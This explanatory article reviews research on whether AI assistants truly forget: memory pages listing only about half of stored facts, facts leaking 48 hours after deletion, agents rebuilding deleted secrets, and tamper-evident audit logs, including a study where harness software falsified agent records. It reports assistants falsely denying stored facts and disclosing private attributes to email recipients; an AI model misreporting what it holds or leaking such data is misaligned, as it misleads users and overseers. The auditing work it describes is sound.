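The first two columns of figures are for ordinary chats. The researchers summarise the gap as about 20%, but this is in percentage points of all 83 attributes. The pages listed only about half of what the assistants could repeat. ChatGPT had stored 67 attributes, including some that came out only when the researchers asked more general questions. Its page listed 33, so a user who assumed the page was complete would have been wrong about the other 34.

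Claude's gap of zero means that the two totals were equal, at 21 attributes each, but at least five stored attributes were still missing from its page. Claude had stored 26 in all, counting every attribute that appeared on the page, in answers to direct questions or in reply to "What do you remember about me?"

Asking the assistant "What do you remember about me?" was no substitute for checking the page. ChatGPT named 26 attributes, fewer than the 33 on its page, and Claude named five. Questions about a specific fact could fail too. Copilot denied knowing one user's birth date when asked for it, then revealed it in response to a different kind of prompt. An auditor who had asked only once would have recorded the false denial as true.

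Memories that users can't see may still reach other people. When the researchers gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to send messages, it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to the recipient at least once, although the user had not mentioned them in that conversation.

### Forty-eight hours after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Their measure is the leakage rate:

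leakage rate = answers that reveal the correct planted fact / all answers to questions about planted facts

They used direct questions and trickier prompts, such as an urgent demand to complete the sentence "my blood type is" or tasks that required the fact.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, devious prompts | Pasted documents, direct questions | Pasted documents, devious prompts | Mean |
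|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT still produced facts about a user's ulcerative colitis, approved work visa and estrangement from their parents. Someone who had deleted everything and found an empty memory page would reasonably have believed this information was gone.

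The leaks don't necessarily show that a company broke its promises. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to remove deleted chats, and the test took place on about the second day. Repeating the questions after a month would distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. The problem with Gemini's figures is that the option to delete its saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers could delete only its chats.

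Guessing is a more serious worry. The study had no control accounts, meaning accounts that had never received the facts. An assistant is very unlikely to guess that a user has ulcerative colitis, but it could easily guess their gender or relationship status. Relationship status and alcohol use were among the facts that ChatGPT leaked. Repeating questions makes this worse when one correct answer is enough to count an attribute as stored, as in the comparison with memory pages. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, six attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Jarin and colleagues labelled wrong answers separately but don't report how many there were, which would help show how much guessing went on.

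The number of users is also very small. Copilot's results show why this matters. With ordinary chats, deletion hardly changed its leakage on direct questions, which was 24.8% while saved memories remained and 23.8% afterwards. With pasted documents, it fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Deletion may have failed on a single account, and thousands of questions to the same few accounts cannot show how often that happens. If the unit is the account, two clean accounts leave a 95% upper bound of about 78% on the share of accounts with leaks. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such a small number, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

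ChatGPT's results may also cover two different memory systems, because OpenAI replaced its memory design in June 2026, during the tests. The study is strong evidence that memory pages can omit facts and that some facts can remain after deletion. Its percentages are a poor guide to what an average user would experience, and its ranking of the five assistants could change with the next update.

### Rebuilding a deleted fact

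*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that FORGETMENOT lacks. It compares two versions of an agent that are identical except for one message. The first agent receives an invented secret code and stores a summary of its records, and the original message is then deleted. The second receives a harmless message instead. The difference between the two recovery rates is the effect of the exposure.

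The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked each agent for the code once. The exposed agents gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of a second 200 with unfamiliar kinds of content. The unexposed agents gave it in 0 of 200 cases in each set, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of lucky guesses is about 1.5%.

The summary copied the original records word for word, which makes this result less surprising. In a more revealing experiment, the researchers used codes made of a region, a word and a number, and stored the three parts in separate records with a public rule for joining them, so the complete code appeared nowhere in the agent's memory. Three models still rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of codes. When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered the whole code, but in most cases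 the models still gave the region and the word. An auditor who counted only complete recoveries would have missed this partial leak.

The same thing can happen with everyday facts. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user who wants an assistant to forget that they live in Paris. Deleting the two messages that say so isn't enough, because the assistant can work out the city from two later messages.

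To fix this, Saleh and colleagues track where each item came from, and every summary includes a list of the records it drew on. When the user deletes a record, the software also removes every summary that used it and rebuilds those summaries from the remaining records. Recovery fell to zero in every case where they tried this. A filter that only stopped the agent from saving the secret again did not help with the summary that already contained it.

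Origin tracking works this well only if the list of origins is complete, as it was by design in the benchmark. Real assistants write memories from a mixture of old notes and new messages, and it may be unclear which of them mattered. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a memory store in which each entry is signed and lists its parent entries, with an estimate of how much each contributed. They designed it to stop malicious instructions from spreading through memory, but deletion would need the same links. In one of their simulations, the estimated link weakens with each rewriting, from 0.9 at the first to about 0.2 at the fifth, so a system that ignored weak links would eventually be unable to trace a memory to its origin.

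Deleting an exchange's own entries from an assistant's memory can leave traces of the exchange, even if the assistant stops repeating the information in it. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested a method that excludes those entries from a model's memory. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was told to forget them, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. The exchange may have influenced other entries before it was deleted.

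In one version of AfterDeleteBench, the researchers asked for answers in a format that their scoring program did not read. Two models officially scored zero, although 77 and 78 of their 104 replies contained the secret. An auditor can catch such a mistake by including some facts that the assistant certainly still holds. If the test can't find those either, a score of zero is not evidence that information was deleted. Saleh and colleagues included no such facts, so they can't say what share of normally retrievable information survived deletion.

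### Network traffic, access requests and hardware

All these tests depend on what an assistant says. Other evidence doesn't pass through the model, and each kind can settle a different question.

Network traffic shows when a device sends data, how much it sends and to which server. If a speaker uploads a large burst of data while its light is off, the auditor has good reason to suspect a false denial. Encryption usually hides the content, though researchers who control the device can sometimes get around this, as they did with an Amazon Echo. A lack of traffic is weaker evidence that the device isn't recording, since it might store sound and upload it the next day, or use a mobile connection that the auditor isn't watching. Traffic reveals almost nothing about whether a chat assistant's provider stores messages, because every message has to reach the provider's servers either way.

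Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can make a data access request to get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company must also tell them why it uses the data and, where possible, how long it will keep it. It normally has one month to reply. The researchers who studied ChatGPT's saved memories obtained their data through such requests.

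Access requests are more useful when combined with planted facts. If the auditor plants an invented allergy, the assistant mentions it a week later, and the company's reply doesn't include it, the auditor has shown that the reply is incomplete. If the allergy appears in neither the assistant's answers nor the company's reply, the company may have deleted it or may be holding it somewhere else. Bystanders have the same right of access in principle, but it is hard for them to use. A stranger photographed by someone's glasses in a restaurant would have to know about the picture and then help the company find it without an account name.

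Hardware inspection is best for lights and switches. An engineer can open a laptop, trace whether the lamp and the camera sensor share a power line, and measure the voltage at both while the camera starts and stops. If they share one, the engineer doesn't need hundreds of trials to show that software can't power one without the other. But the finding covers only that version of the hardware.

### Logs that reveal later edits

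An auditor with access to a company's logs still has to consider whether someone has changed them. A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry in the chain includes a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it.

Suppose a voice app logs how many seconds of sound it has kept and gives each entry a toy fingerprint. The app multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number of seconds, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

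| Entry | Seconds kept | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 | 68 | 23 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 × 68 + 8 = 688 | 9 | 44 |

If the company later changes entry 2 from 45 seconds to 0, that entry's fingerprint becomes 23. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 68, so the two entries no longer match. The company could recalculate all the fingerprints, but the last one would then be 44, and anyone who had written down the original 9 would know that the log had changed.

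The toy version is easy to cheat, because 142 seconds would produce the same fingerprint as 45. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

The protection depends on someone outside the company holding a copy of the last fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes fingerprints of batches of entries on a public blockchain, at a cost of about $2.30 per 100,000 events. A company could also cut entries off the end, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. To reveal this, *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, stores the chain's length and last fingerprint in a separate file. But that file is on the same computer, so someone who controls the computer could change both the chain and the file.

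A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their aims. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by making the software around a coding agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

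Careful reading doesn't solve this either. When the researchers altered 115 records from other runs, groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% of the changes. The language model with the highest detection rate, 85%, also flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

Dai and colleagues did succeed with a second log. They kept their own record of everything that passed between the model and the software around it, and compared the two logs in both directions. In their main test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted in a widely used coding tool, which had omitted some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 runs, although the records looked orderly.

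A consumer service rarely has a second, independent party keeping its own record. If a small company builds its app on another company's model, the model provider could confirm which messages it received. When one company runs the app, the model and the storage, no outsider sees what passes between them, so outsiders usually can't confirm or refute a claim that nothing is kept.

### An audit log is also a record

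A log that proves a camera was off at night also shows when somebody used it during the day. Under the broad meaning of recording, a service with a thorough audit log can't truthfully tell its users that it records nothing. An accurate answer might be "I haven't kept the picture. The service has kept an entry showing that it received one at 14:02."

An audit log that can prove more about what a system did may also reveal more private information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, actions, outputs and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did. Following this advice literally would mean recording everything the agent perceives, which can include a medical question or a photograph of a stranger.

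Storing fingerprints in place of content reduces the problem. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate that a thousand log entries of this kind take up about half a megabyte, compared with hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand full screenshots. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content, store it apart from the chain, and give each event its own key, so that the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand. This works while the operator cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

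The separation should also make deletion possible. If the company destroys the encrypted content, the chain of fingerprints stays intact, and the log shows that something existed without showing what it was. But times and the names of the tools used remain readable, and an ordinary fingerprint can reveal a short fact, such as a birth date. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer can calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. Shah and Kathrotia recommend preventing this with fingerprints that also require a secret key.

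Origin tracking causes a sharper conflict when a user deletes a chat but keeps the note made from it. Shah and Kathrotia say that a system must keep the parts of a conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as it keeps the memory, because otherwise nobody can check where the memory came from. The provider could offer to delete the note as well, or to keep it and mark its origin as deleted. It should not secretly keep the chat to improve its audit trail.

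The status list should therefore include audit logs and state what they contain and how long they are kept. Omitting them would falsely imply that they don't exist, even though their purpose is to protect the user.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act includes a logging requirement, but it won't apply to most products that people talk to at home. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary chat assistant normally falls outside the category. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirement. Zhao gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

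*Right to History* (2026) notes that Article 19 sets a six-month minimum for keeping such logs. Article 12(3) of the Act, as reprinted by the data protection firm DATUREX, adds requirements for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features. These systems must log each period of use, the database searched, and the input data that led to a match. The law will therefore sometimes require a company to keep a stranger's picture, so an assistant connected to such a system could not honestly promise to discard it.

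Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It also doesn't specify who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. *Right to History* notes that Article 12 also assumes a central provider, which is a problem when someone runs an agent on their own computer. No company then controls the log, and the same person is provider, user and overseer.

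The AI Act's duties to inform people have applied since August 2, 2026, and national authorities enforce them. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people into biometric categories must tell the people exposed to it, including bystanders. But Article 50 does not require an assistant to reveal that it remembers a user or that its provider keeps a copy.

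That duty comes mainly from the GDPR, which requires companies to tell people what personal data they collect, why they collect it and how long they will keep it. Article 14 extends this, with exceptions, to data that a company obtained from someone else. Article 17 gives people a right to have data erased in many circumstances, and California's privacy law gives people rights to see and delete their data. Jarin and colleagues urge regulators to apply these rights to assistants' long-term memory, and to require companies to disclose any stored information that can influence later answers. ChatGPT's memory page would not have met that standard, because it left out 34 of the 67 attributes ChatGPT had stored.

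A company can satisfy a duty to inform with a privacy notice that few people read. None of these laws requires it to run a known-state test on its lights, memory pages or assistant, or to publish how often they are wrong.
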